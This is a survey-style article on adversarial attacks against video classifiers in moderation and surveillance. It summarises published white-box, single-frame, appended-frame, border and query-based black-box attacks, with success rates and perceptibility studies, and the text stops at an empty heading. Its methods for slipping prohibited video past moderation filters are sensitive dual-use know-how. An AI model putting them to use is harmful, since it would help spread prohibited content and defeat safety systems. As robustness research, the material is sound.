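# Adversarial robustness of video classifiers in content moderation and surveillance

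## How video classifiers read frames, and what an attack changes

A video classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a sequence of frames and returns a label, which may be an action such as "playing violin", a policy category such as "violence", or "anomaly". Platforms run these models on uploads to find material that breaks their rules. Surveillance operators want them because there are too many cameras for the available human monitors, according to Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*.

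Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the correct label when someone deliberately alters its input. The usual alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a change small enough that a viewer sees the same video, but chosen to make the model mislabel it. Random noise causes mislabeling far less often, even when the noise is much larger (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016). Research on adversarial perturbations began with still images. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018), Wei, Zhu and Su attacked an action classifier and believed their attack was the first on video. Video attacks have since followed much the same path as image attacks, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025).

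### From file to label

Software decodes a compressed ten-second video at 30 frames per second into 300 still frames. A rule then selects which frames to analyse, a step called frame sampling. The model takes a short stack of these frames, often 8 to 32, as one input, called a clip. Before that, the software resizes and crops each selected frame to the model's input size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels, and rescales the brightness values. The model outputs a score for every label for each clip. An aggregation step combines the clip scores into one result for the video, and a moderation or alarm system compares that result with a threshold to decide whether to flag the video. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source robustness benchmark built around the same stages, except the threshold, with 30 classifiers behind a common interface.

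A video classifier's label can depend only on the parts of the video it samples. In *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2017), Wang, Xiong and colleagues pointed out that even 64 frames cover only a small portion of a ten-second video. Because neighbouring frames look nearly alike, they instead divide the video into a fixed number of equal segments and take one short snippet at random from each. The amount of computation stays the same for a video of any length, and the snippets span the whole video, although the gaps between them grow as the video gets longer. A system that takes 16 single frames from 300 leaves about 95% of them unread.

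Wang and colleagues proposed five aggregation functions, including the average, the maximum and the average of the few highest scores. The choice of function can decide whether a video is flagged. If four clips receive "violence" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the maximum flags the video. Under the maximum, an attacker hiding a violent video must push every clip below the threshold, but can get a harmless video flagged by manipulating one clip. Under the mean, if four harmless clips each score 0.1, raising one clip is not enough to trigger a false alarm, and raising two works only if both get close to 1.

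Sultani and colleagues' surveillance model is a video anomaly detector, which scores each part of a recording for unusual events. It divides the recording into 32 segments, runs a network over every 16-frame clip, averages the clips' features within each segment and turns each average into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Their recordings average 7,247 frames, about four minutes, so a typical segment lasts seven or eight seconds and holds about 14 clips. The model processes every frame, but a half-second event fills only about one of the 14 clips averaged for its segment.

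With the threshold at 50%, the detector had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal test videos, compared with 27.2% and 3.1% for two earlier methods. Even without any attack, it missed a burglary in a dark scene and raised false alarms over insects flying in front of the camera and a crowd gathered to watch a relay race. Any count of an attack's successes has to exclude errors like these.

### Model types and datasets

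The simplest design applies an image network to each frame and pools the results. If it pools by plain averaging, the order of the frames doesn't affect the output. A recurrent design processes the features of each frame in order and keeps a memory of earlier frames, so a change to an early frame can still affect the output many frames later. Wei and colleagues found that recurrent networks with longer memory (LSTM and GRU) were easier to fool than plain recurrent networks, and attributed the difference to that memory.

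3D convolutional networks, such as C3D and I3D, slide their filters across time as well as height and width, so they respond to motion within a clip. Some systems add optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between adjacent frames, as a second input stream. Video transformers, such as TimeSformer and Video Swin, cut the clip into patches and use computed weights to set how much each patch contributes to the representation of the others, across space and time.

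A video-language model is a language model that takes sampled frames as input and answers in text. The frames first pass through a video encoder, which is often a public foundation model, a large network trained on general video. Developers either freeze this encoder and build on its output or train it further on their own data, as Lu, Yu and colleagues describe in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025). An attacker can therefore have an exact copy of the encoder even when the rest of the system is secret.

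Most experiments in the literature use action datasets. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) has 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions at 25 frames per second and 320 × 240 pixels, with a mean length of 7.21 seconds. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) notes that these clips come from only about 2,500 distinct videos, and that seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair. It introduces Kinetics-400, which was built to avoid this problem and has 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, covering 400 actions. Its labels are incomplete, so a classifier's answer is sometimes marked wrong when it correctly describes the clip. For example, a clip of someone texting while driving probably has only one of those two labels, though both are in the list.

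UCF-Crime, the dataset of Sultani and colleagues, is closer to surveillance footage. It contains 1,900 untrimmed videos totaling 128 hours. Half are normal, and half show one of 13 kinds of anomaly, such as fighting, robbery or road accidents. The annotators found the videos on YouTube and LiveLeak, and discarded edited footage and any video in which the anomaly was unclear. The footage is from real cameras, but incidents are far more common in it than on any working camera.

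### The attack as an optimisation problem

To a model, a clip is an array X of T × H × W × C numbers: T frames, each H pixels high and W wide, with C colour channels. A perturbation δ is an array of the same shape, which the attacker adds to X. For a classifier F and a correct label y, Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, write the attack as

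maximise L(F(X + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so if that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, and p selects the norm used to measure it.

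The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A clip of 16 colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels has 2,408,448 values. If every value changes by 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the L-infinity norm is 8 and the L2 norm is about 12,400. If one value changes by 200 and the rest stay the same, both norms are 200. An L-infinity budget of 8 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 budget of 200 allows only the second. Plinskiy and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range per value, for attacks with full access to the model.

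The standard way to search for δ is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced for images under the name "basic iterative method". Each round starts by running the current input through the model and computing the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value: whether a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attack keeps only the sign, plus or minus, and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. Last comes clipping, which pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original or left the range 0 to 255. As a formula, one round is

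X′ₙ₊₁ = Clip{X′ₙ + α · sign(∇L(F(X′ₙ), y))}, starting from X′₀ = X.

Here is one round for three pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| Original value | Value before the round | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 124 | +0.003 | 126 | 126 |
| 120 | 128 | +0.0001 | 130 | 128 |
| 252 | 254 | +0.7 | 256 | 255 |

The first value can take the full step. The second had already used up its budget, so clipping returns it to 128. The third could go to 260 within its budget, but pixel values cannot exceed 255. Before clipping, all three moved by the same amount, although their gradients differ by a factor of thousands, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient.

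Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, and "projection" is the general term for the clipping. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the search at a random point within the budget and restart it from many such points in case a run gets stuck. They ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from two datasets of very small images, so applying the conjecture to video is an extrapolation.

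An attack's strength on a video classifier depends a good deal on its settings. Kinfu and Vidal attacked a 3D convolutional network on UCF101 and measured the loss for many combinations of step size and number of steps. The attack was strongest only in a narrow range of step sizes α, centred at roughly α = 0.2(ε + 1) for a perturbation budget ε, or 1.8 for a budget of 8. Smaller steps made the attack very weak, and larger ones also weakened it. The undefended model's accuracy fell from 92.3% on clean videos to around 2% under attack. A badly chosen α would have made the same model look much more robust, which is a reason to distrust reports of high robustness that do not give the attack's settings.

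### What time adds

The most obvious difference between video and images is size. One 224 × 224 colour frame has about 150,000 values, and a 16-frame clip has sixteen times as many. This gives the attacker more places to hide a change, but every round of the attack takes more computation. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) name this growth in complexity and computation as a main reason robustness is harder to evaluate for video than for images.

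An attacker can also leave some frames unchanged. Wei and colleagues multiply δ by a mask of zeros and ones that confines the change to selected frames. Against some models, changing a few frames, or even one, is enough. They measure the perturbation with the L2,1 norm, which adds up the L2 norms of the individual frames. Spreading a change of a given L2 size evenly over 16 frames, instead of putting it all into one, makes its L2,1 norm four times as large, so the search favours perturbations that change few frames.

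The loss does not depend on frames that the system never samples, so their gradient is zero and I-FGSM leaves them unchanged. This helps the attacker only if they know the sampling rule. If the attacker perturbs 16 of 300 frames and the system independently samples 16 at random, on average fewer than one perturbed frame reaches the model. Published attacks often avoid this problem by defining X as the array that enters the network, after sampling and resizing. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that reported robustness can reflect such protocol choices as much as the model's behaviour.

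Finally, viewers watch frames in sequence, and neither L-infinity nor L2 depends on their order. Adding 8 to every value of every frame brightens the video slightly. Adding 8 to the odd frames and subtracting 8 from the even ones gives the same two norms, but makes the picture jump by 16 levels many times a second. Kurakin and colleagues kept their budgets to 16 or less because changes of that size look like faint noise, if people notice them at all, but they were judging still images. Some video attacks account for flicker. Kinfu and Vidal describe one that shifts the colour of each whole frame uniformly. Its objective includes a "thickness" term that keeps the shifts small and a "roughness" term that penalises changes in the shift over time. A budget of 8/255 is therefore convenient as a standard for comparing attacks, but it is weak evidence that people would fail to notice one.

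### Goals, access and success

In moderation, the attacker usually wants a missed detection, where a prohibited video scores below the threshold. Other attackers want a false alarm, either to get harmless material flagged or to overwhelm an operator with alerts. An attacker may also want the model to return one particular wrong label. In that case, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and lowers the loss, so the plus sign in front of α becomes a minus. With only two labels, any error is a missed detection or a false alarm. Many of the errors possible with 400 actions are trivial. Confusing two swimming strokes, for example, counts as a success for the attack but would matter to few operators.

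A white-box attack uses full access to the model's parameters, which I-FGSM and PGD need to compute gradients. A black-box attack, which lacks this access, may send inputs to the model and learn from the outputs, or it may rely on transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target. Lu and colleagues object that in most transfer studies the surrogate shares the target's dataset and list of labels, which an outsider often would not know. Their attack assumes access only to the public encoder on which the target is built.

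An attacker who uploads a video controls the file before the platform processes it, but someone walking past a surveillance camera cannot set individual pixel values.

So far δ has been specific to one clip. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many videos, and the attacker finds it by maximising the average loss over a collection of them. The attacker can prepare it in advance, whereas computing a new δ for each clip is too slow for many live streams. In tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, the average processing time per attacked video ranged from about 2 to 36 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, depending on the model.

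Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified videos that the model misclassifies after the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test videos that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 videos right and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those, the ASR is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%. Some papers, including the one by Wei and colleagues, instead report a "fooling rate", the share of adversarial videos that the model misclassifies. In this example, the fooling rate would be 80% if it included videos the model already had wrong and 75% if it excluded them.

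## Laboratory attacks with full access to the model

An attacker with full access to an undefended video classifier can almost always make it mislabel a clip by changing every frame. Much of the white-box research therefore focuses on how few frames an attacker needs to change. The number depends on how the model combines frames, and for several well-known designs one frame is usually enough.

### Errors that carry over to later frames

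Wei and colleagues attacked recurrent classifiers. They expected the network's memory to carry an error from an early frame into later ones, which would let the attack leave most of the video unchanged.

Their search has no fixed perturbation budget. It looks for the perturbation E that solves

minimise λ‖M · E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(F(X + M · E), y) over E.

M is the mask that selects the frames, ℓ is the loss, and the constant λ sets the price of a larger change.

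The L2,1 norm is the sum of the L2 norms of the changes to each frame, ‖E‖₂,₁ = ‖E₁‖₂ + … + ‖E_T‖₂, where E_t is the change to frame t. If each of 16 frames has a change with an L2 norm of 1, the whole perturbation has an L2 norm of √16 = 4 and an L2,1 norm of 16. If one frame has a change with an L2 norm of 4 and the others have none, both norms are 4. The L2,1 penalty is therefore a quarter as large for the second perturbation.

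Even when the mask allowed changes everywhere, the perturbations shrank as the video went on. In one example, the model labelled a crawling baby as someone playing basketball. The last 20 frames had almost no perturbation, yet the model mislabelled each of them. Wei and colleagues then used the mask to allow changes only in the first few frames of 40-frame videos from UCF101.

| Frames changed, of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
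|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

The last column matters because the search does not cap the size of the change. Going from 40 frames to one raised the mean perturbation about 28-fold. Wei and colleagues judged the altered frames to be indistinguishable from the originals, but they supported this with example pictures, not a test with viewers.

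Altering fewer frames also makes the attack faster to compute. One round of the search took 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds with one. But the effect can fade. In one of four illustrated videos with the first eight frames altered, the network returned to the correct label for the last four frames.

Memory only partly explains why changing some of the frames fools a model. In a further test, Wei and colleagues changed the first 20 of the 40 frames. They went back to an L2 penalty because the L2,1 penalty would have made the perturbation sparser within those 20 frames and left less to carry over. The attack fooled the LSTM and GRU models every time and the plain recurrent network in 95.2% of cases. In 87.3% of cases, it also fooled a model that averages the frame features. That model cannot carry an error forward, but half of the frames it averages are perturbed. A universal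 perturbation worked nearly as well, with a fooling rate of 95.2% on test videos not used to compute it.

### One frame is often enough

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, attacked I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, none of which has a recurrent network. SlowFast runs two 3D convolutional networks side by side at different frame rates, and ir-CSN is a deeper 3D network that splits its filters into parts that need less computation. All three models came already trained from a public code library. Hwang and colleagues randomly picked ten test videos for each of the 400 actions in Kinetics-400, 4,000 in all, and used clips of 32 frames.

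Hwang and colleagues applied I-FGSM to a single frame of each 32-frame clip. The attack runs for 30 rounds with a step of ε/30, so a pixel's value can change by the full limit ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. They attacked each frame position separately, then reported fooling rates for each model's most vulnerable position: the 31st frame for I3D, the 29th for SlowFast and the first for ir-CSN. Values of ε are on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

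| Model | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Perturbations with a budget of 2, less than 1% of the brightness range, still fooled every model more than half the time when applied to one frame in 32.

How the models are built determines which frames are vulnerable. In I3D, they are every fourth frame from 3 to 31. I3D's first layer moves a five-frame filter through the clip two frames at a time (a temporal stride of 2). The next layer keeps every second result, so 32 frames become eight sets of features. Hwang and colleagues measured the filter's average weights for the five frames as 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame in each window counts for more than the other four together.

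If the layer pads the start of the clip with two blank frames, as is usual for a filter of this length, the windows that remain after both steps are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. The fifth frames of these windows are frames 3, 7, 11 and so on, which are exactly the vulnerable ones. A perturbation to any other frame is multiplied only by the small weights.

SlowFast has a different pattern of vulnerability, which comes from its two pathways. The fast pathway takes all 32 frames, and the slow pathway takes only every fourth frame, from frame 1 to frame 29. The eight frames that enter both pathways are the vulnerable ones.

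The early layers of ir-CSN have a stride of 1 and treat all frames alike, so its vulnerability is spread fairly evenly across the frames. With a budget of 16, even the least vulnerable frame gave a fooling rate of 75.4%.

Hwang and colleagues checked their explanation by replacing the computed perturbation with uniform random noise. The noise fooled the models far less often, but it produced the same periodic pattern in I3D and SlowFast. The pattern therefore comes from the models and not from the attack's search method.

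Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, found a similar dependence on position. Their attack adds noise and moves pixels slightly within a frame, which makes the frame look a little shaky. It chooses the frame by Bayesian optimisation, which searches with few trials. Mu and colleagues argued that a slight rotation or rescaling looks natural but produces a large L2,1 norm, so they limited the change with the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures.

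They tested 200 UCF101 videos of 40 frames each, changing one frame per video and allowing 100 rounds of search.

| Change to one frame | Fooling rate, I3D | Fooling rate, CNN+LSTM (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, first frame | 10.1% | 52.8% |
| Moved pixels, first frame | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| Both, first frame | 47.6% | 56.2% |
| Both, chosen frame | 99.9% | 57.2% |

Choosing the frame doubled the fooling rate on I3D, which fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that the first frame is not one of I3D's vulnerable frames. On the recurrent model it added only one percentage point, because the search usually picked an early frame, as error propagation would predict. Mu and colleagues also tried every frame in turn on 100 videos, which gave the same fooling rates as Bayesian optimisation but took 70 seconds per video instead of 16. The attack therefore seems unable to raise the fooling rate on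 the recurrent model much above 57% by changing only one frame.

The near-perfect result on I3D depends on how much the attacker may change the video. When the altered video had to keep a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.96 to the original, the attack still fooled I3D in 96.2% of cases. At 0.98, the rate fell to 35.4%.

The first row of the table is Mu and colleagues' rerun of the attack by Wei and colleagues. Its result for the recurrent model is close to the original 59.7%, but its result for I3D is hard to reconcile with other work. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, 2021), the conference version of the one-frame paper, reports 81% on I3D, 72% on SlowFast and 68% on ir-CSN for a rerun of the same attack. The two reruns used different datasets and settings. Mu and colleagues' figure for I3D rose from 10.1% to 40.5% when they allowed 500 rounds and limited the L2,1 norm directly. A low score for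 an older attack in a newer paper may therefore be due more to how the attack was rerun than to the attack itself.

### What viewers notice

At 30 frames per second, a single altered frame is on screen for 33 milliseconds. Hwang and colleagues tested whether people notice it, using 15 participants, which is enough to meet an international recommendation for judging television pictures. They made 48 altered videos by attacking four videos on three models at four attack budgets.

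Participants watched the original and the altered version in random order, for three seconds each with a grey screen in between, then said whether they had noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, to measure how often people report a difference that is not there. Participants also compared the altered frames with the originals as still pictures, each shown for two seconds. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues included videos altered by a colour-flickering attack.

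Participants found the altered stills more easily as the budget grew. With the videos, they reported a difference less often than for pairs of identical originals, so they did no better than guessing. They detected the flickering attack easily. Hwang gives separate detection rates for two of the I3D examples.

| Example | Shown as | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Still picture | 13% | 40% | 87% | 87% |
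| First | Video | 7% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Second | Still picture | 13% | 53% | 87% | 93% |
| Second | Video | 7% | 0% | 13% | 7% |

With 15 participants, 7% is one person. The gap between stills and videos is too wide to be due to chance, but the figure for any single video is imprecise because the sample is small. When none of 15 people notices a change, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. All the altered videos came from only four originals.

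Participants saw the original for comparison, which a moderator normally does not, so the change was easier to notice than in real moderation. However, they could not pause the video, which made the change harder to notice. A moderator who pauses on the altered frame sees a still picture, and 13 of the 15 participants noticed the change in each of these two stills at the common budget of 8.

The result does not extend to the universal version of the attack, which uses one perturbation across many videos. For this version, Hwang and colleagues used budgets of 32 to 64, two to four times the largest budget the participants saw. At a budget of 32, a perturbation computed from 1,500 videos fooled each of the three models on more than 80% of 1,000 new videos. A variant for live streams uses the same kind of perturbation.

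### Changes outside the original picture

Some attacks leave every original pixel unchanged and put the perturbation beside the content. Viewers can see the addition but may have no reason to suspect it.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added dummy frames with the text "thanks for watching" to the end of a clip and perturbed only those frames. In their example, the plain frames did not change the model's classification of a bench press, but the perturbed frames changed it to surfing. They attacked six models with 500 correctly classified videos from UCF101 and HMDB51, a similar dataset with 51 actions. Two perturbed frames were enough to reach fooling rates between 95.1% and 100%.

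Perturbing the original frames worked just as often as perturbing the end card, but the end card needed a smaller perturbation, about a tenth of the size for one of the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding the same end card to every video makes the videos look more alike to the classifier and so moves each one closer to the boundary between labels.

The end card was less dependable for harder goals. A universal version fooled one model on 98.4% of UCF101 videos. It fooled another model, a version of I3D, on 69.3% of UCF101 videos but only 2.3% of HMDB51 videos. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label on UCF101, the end card succeeded against that I3D model in 27.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for a perturbation of the original frames.

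The set-up also favoured the attack. The models took 28 frames as input, so the two perturbed frames made up 7% of the input and frame sampling could not leave them out. If an attacker appends two frames to a 300-frame video and the system samples 16 frames at random, it has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two.

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, put the perturbation in a thin border around the picture. They had in mind an uploader who wants to get forbidden material past a video site's moderation filter without hiding any of it from viewers. The attacker computes one border and uses it on every frame of every video, so it does not flicker. The researchers tested it on a 3D convolutional network that takes 16-frame clips at 112 × 112 pixels. The network's accuracy on UCF101 was 85.95% without a border. The next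 table gives its accuracy with borders of different widths.

| Border | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 84.94% | 84.73% | 84.75% | 84.59% |
| Random noise | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| Adversarial | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |

The black and random borders do little harm, so the damage comes from the computed pattern rather than from the border itself. At this resolution, though, a four-pixel border takes up about 13% of the enlarged picture, and its pixels may have any colour, so the usual kind of perturbation budget does not apply.

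Preprocessing can also weaken the border attack. In a parallel test on still images, Żołna and colleagues shrank the bordered picture back to the original size before classification. Accuracy with a one-pixel border rose from 10.53% to 56.12%, although a four-pixel border still reduced it to 1.19%. They did not report a test with cropping, but a system that analyses only the centre of each frame would discard the border.

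### Attacking the parts of a model

More recent white-box work has looked inside the model for weak components. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, attacked models made up of several sub-networks, the experts, and a small network, the router, which assigns each clip to them. The output is

F(x) = w₁(x)E₁(x) + … + w_M(x)E_M(x),

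where Eᵢ(x) is the set of label scores from expert i and wᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The tested models had four experts and used only the router's first choice for each clip, which saves computation. Because the router works from the same pixels as the experts, a perturbation can change which expert handles the clip.

The joint attack raises the loss of the whole model while steering the router towards the expert it ranked lowest for the clean clip, on the assumption that this expert is the easiest to fool. An extra term in the objective favours perturbations that change the output greatly relative to their size. The attack may alter every frame, and it takes smaller steps on frames where the gradient has been large.

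The target model in the main test had already been trained on attacked clips (adversarial training). Its accuracy on clean UCF101 videos was 49.8%. The table shows its robust accuracy at two attack budgets.

| Attack | 8/255 | 14/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the router only | 42.20% | 39.34% |
| Router only, steering to the lowest-ranked expert | 18.13% | 15.82% |
| PGD on the whole model | 22.09% | 14.84% |
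| Joint attack | 4.95% | 2.54% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD on the whole model overturned about 56% of the correct answers, and the joint attack overturned about 90%. Testing with PGD alone would have given a robust accuracy more than four times as high as the model's accuracy under the joint attack. A joint attack that disrupts the router without steering it to a chosen destination still reduced robust accuracy to 7.03%, so steering accounts for only a small part of the difference.

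The tested model misclassified half of the clean videos, so these results do not show how a more accurate model would perform under attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues also propose a training method to defend against the joint attack.

### From full access to an outsider's attack

Wang, Liu and colleagues chose the white-box setting because it probes a model more deeply, and because a defence that withstands white-box attacks can typically withstand weaker ones. These are good reasons for a developer looking for flaws. A successful white-box attack proves that a damaging perturbation of a given size exists for the model, but an outsider would still have to find it without the model's gradients.

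Żołna and colleagues considered full access a realistic assumption because an attacker can compute an attack on one model and transfer it to another. The transfer results from these white-box studies are too uneven to support that as a general rule. Wei and colleagues found fooling rates of 66.7% to 97.1% between models, but those models differed mainly in how they combined the frame features. Chen and colleagues computed their end cards on five models and tested them on a sixth, and the fooling rate ranged from 2.0% to 77.6% depending on which model they left out. Mu and colleagues fooled the source model every time by altering seven frames per video, but found that transfer between recurrent and purely convolutional models was much weaker.

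The joint attack on mixture-of-experts models also became much weaker when transferred to other models. Computed on a 3D ResNet model, it left that model with 20.2% accuracy, while SlowFast kept 81.8% and R(2+1)D kept 66.9%. Ordinary PGD transferred even less, but that comparison is doubtful because the PGD settings were probably poor. PGD takes repeated steps, which should make it stronger than the single-step FGSM, yet it left its source model at 94.8% accuracy, while FGSM reduced it to 69.4%.

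An outsider also has less control over what reaches the network, because the platform processes the file first. Mu and colleagues observed that added noise may stop working after video compression, and that small movements of pixels survive better.

Public encoders give outsiders some of the access that white-box attacks require. The attack by Lu and colleagues runs the original video, x, and the altered video, x + δ, through such an encoder, f, and pushes the two outputs apart, so it does not need the correct label. In its simplest form, the attack increases ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the outputs. An outsider can compute the gradient of this sum, and so can search the encoder for weaknesses with the same white-box methods as a developer.

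## Laboratory attacks without access to the model

An outsider who cannot see a model's parameters can still attack it by querying it or by transferring an attack from a surrogate model. Query attacks on video classifiers have usually succeeded in the laboratory, using hundreds to hundreds of thousands of queries per video. Transfer attacks can work without queries to the target, but their success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target.

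### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a model labels a clip "bowling" with a probability of 0.900. The attacker adds a faint random pattern, and the probability falls to 0.894. Subtracting the same pattern instead raises it to 0.906. The gap of 0.012 shows how steeply the probability changes in the direction of the pattern. The attacker therefore uses the pattern as it is, but would use its negative if the results were reversed.

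One pattern is a poor guide, so the attacker tries many and averages them, giving more weight to those that made a larger difference. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a method that does this with the formula

ĝ = (1/λσ) · Σₖ δₖ · ℓ(X + σδₖ).

Here ĝ is the estimated gradient, δₖ is the k-th random pattern, σ is the strength of the patterns, ℓ is the loss and λ is the number of queries. Half the patterns are the negatives of the other half, as in the bowling example. The attacker then takes a PGD step with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

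This method needs many queries on video because each pair of queries measures the slope in only one direction, and a clip has as many independent directions as it has values. A clip of 32 colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values, so measuring the slope for each one separately would take 9.6 million queries for a single round of the attack. With far fewer random patterns, most of the estimate is noise.

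### The first query attacks on video

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) presented V-BAD, which they believed was the first black-box attack on video models. The attacker sees only the model's top label and that label's probability.

V-BAD uses public image classifiers to reduce the number of unknowns in a 32-frame clip from 4.8 million to 2,048. It runs each frame through the classifiers and uses backpropagation to guess whether each pixel value should go up or down. It then divides each frame into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. The guesses within a patch stay fixed, and the attack estimates one weight for the whole patch, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse them. V-BAD estimates these weights with NES, using 48 queries per round.

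The resulting estimate is still very rough, though an attack can evidently succeed with it by taking enough steps. Jiang and colleagues measured its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The raw guess from the image models scored about −0.0003, no better than chance. After V-BAD had weighted the patches, the score was 0.0047, roughly ten times what a random direction would typically reach in 4.8 million dimensions. Estimating every pixel separately gave 0.0030.

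The image models nevertheless more than halved the average number of queries in a test on 20 UCF101 categories. V-BAD needed 107,499 queries when it started from random guesses and 49,797 when it started from the guesses of three image models. This is probably because the guesses are useful within a patch, and the weights can correct their sign in the roughly half of patches where it is wrong.

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues picked one correctly classified video per category and limited each attack to 300,000 queries and to changes of at most 5% of the brightness range per pixel (about 13/255).

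| Target model and dataset | Queries, any wrong label | Success | Queries, chosen wrong label | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF101 | 3,642 | 100% | 60,687 | 98.0% |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF101 | 784 | 100% | 84,294 | 93.1% |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 100% | 54,528 | 100% |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 293 | 100% | 70,897 | 97.0% |

These averages cover only successful attacks. If each failed attack on the CNN+LSTM model for UCF101 were counted as the full 300,000 queries, the average for a chosen label would rise from 84,294 to about 99,000.

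Forcing a particular wrong label takes far more queries than forcing any wrong label, partly because the attacker sees only the model's top label and its probability, and so learns nothing about the desired label unless it is already on top. V-BAD therefore starts from a video that really has the desired label and moves it towards the original video in small steps, checking each time that the label has not changed.

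### Key frames, transformations and styles

*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker the same access but uses a different search. The attack mixes the video with one from another class and uses binary search to find the smallest addition that still produces a wrong label. It then adjusts the direction of the change so that a smaller change is enough. The binary search needs only the model's predicted label.

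To save queries, the attack changes only the salient regions of key frames, the parts that stand out from the background. It tests a frame's importance by leaving it unaltered and checking whether the label is still wrong, and with what probability. The table gives the median number of queries per video on UCF101 for a recurrent model (LRCN) and C3D.

| Where the attack may change the video | C3D, any wrong label | LRCN, any wrong label | C3D, chosen wrong label |
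|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 17,998 | 12,360 | 207,945 |
| Key frames | 16,292 | 14,714 | 313,229 |
| Salient regions of key frames | 12,940 | 8,422 | 167,217 |

Most of the reduction in queries came from restricting the regions. Using key frames alone reduced queries by 9% on C3D and increased them on LRCN. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, finding the key frames took about 40% of all queries. Changing a few frames is often enough to fool a model, which white-box attacks can exploit, but an attacker without access to the model must first use queries to find those frames.

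Wei, Chen and colleagues report a fooling rate of 100% in every test. Their attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it can keep a larger change whenever it fails to find a small one. The average change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, was 1.5 to 3.0 when any wrong label counted as success and 9.6 to 12.8 when the attack had to produce a chosen label.

Researchers later looked for other ways to describe a whole video's perturbation with few numbers. Ramesh Babu and colleagues describe an attack that uses geometric transformations to shrink the search space. A single noise pattern shifts, rotates or changes size from frame to frame, and a few numbers per frame specify its movement, so the attacker does not have to search for a new pattern in each frame. Style transfer attacks instead repaint a video in the colours and textures of another picture. A viewer may take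 these large changes for a filter, so the attacker does not have to keep every pixel close to its original value.

The attacks from 2019 targeted recurrent and 3D convolutional networks, not video transformers or video-language models. Their query counts are therefore weak evidence of how many queries an attack on a current system would need.

### Reinforcement learning

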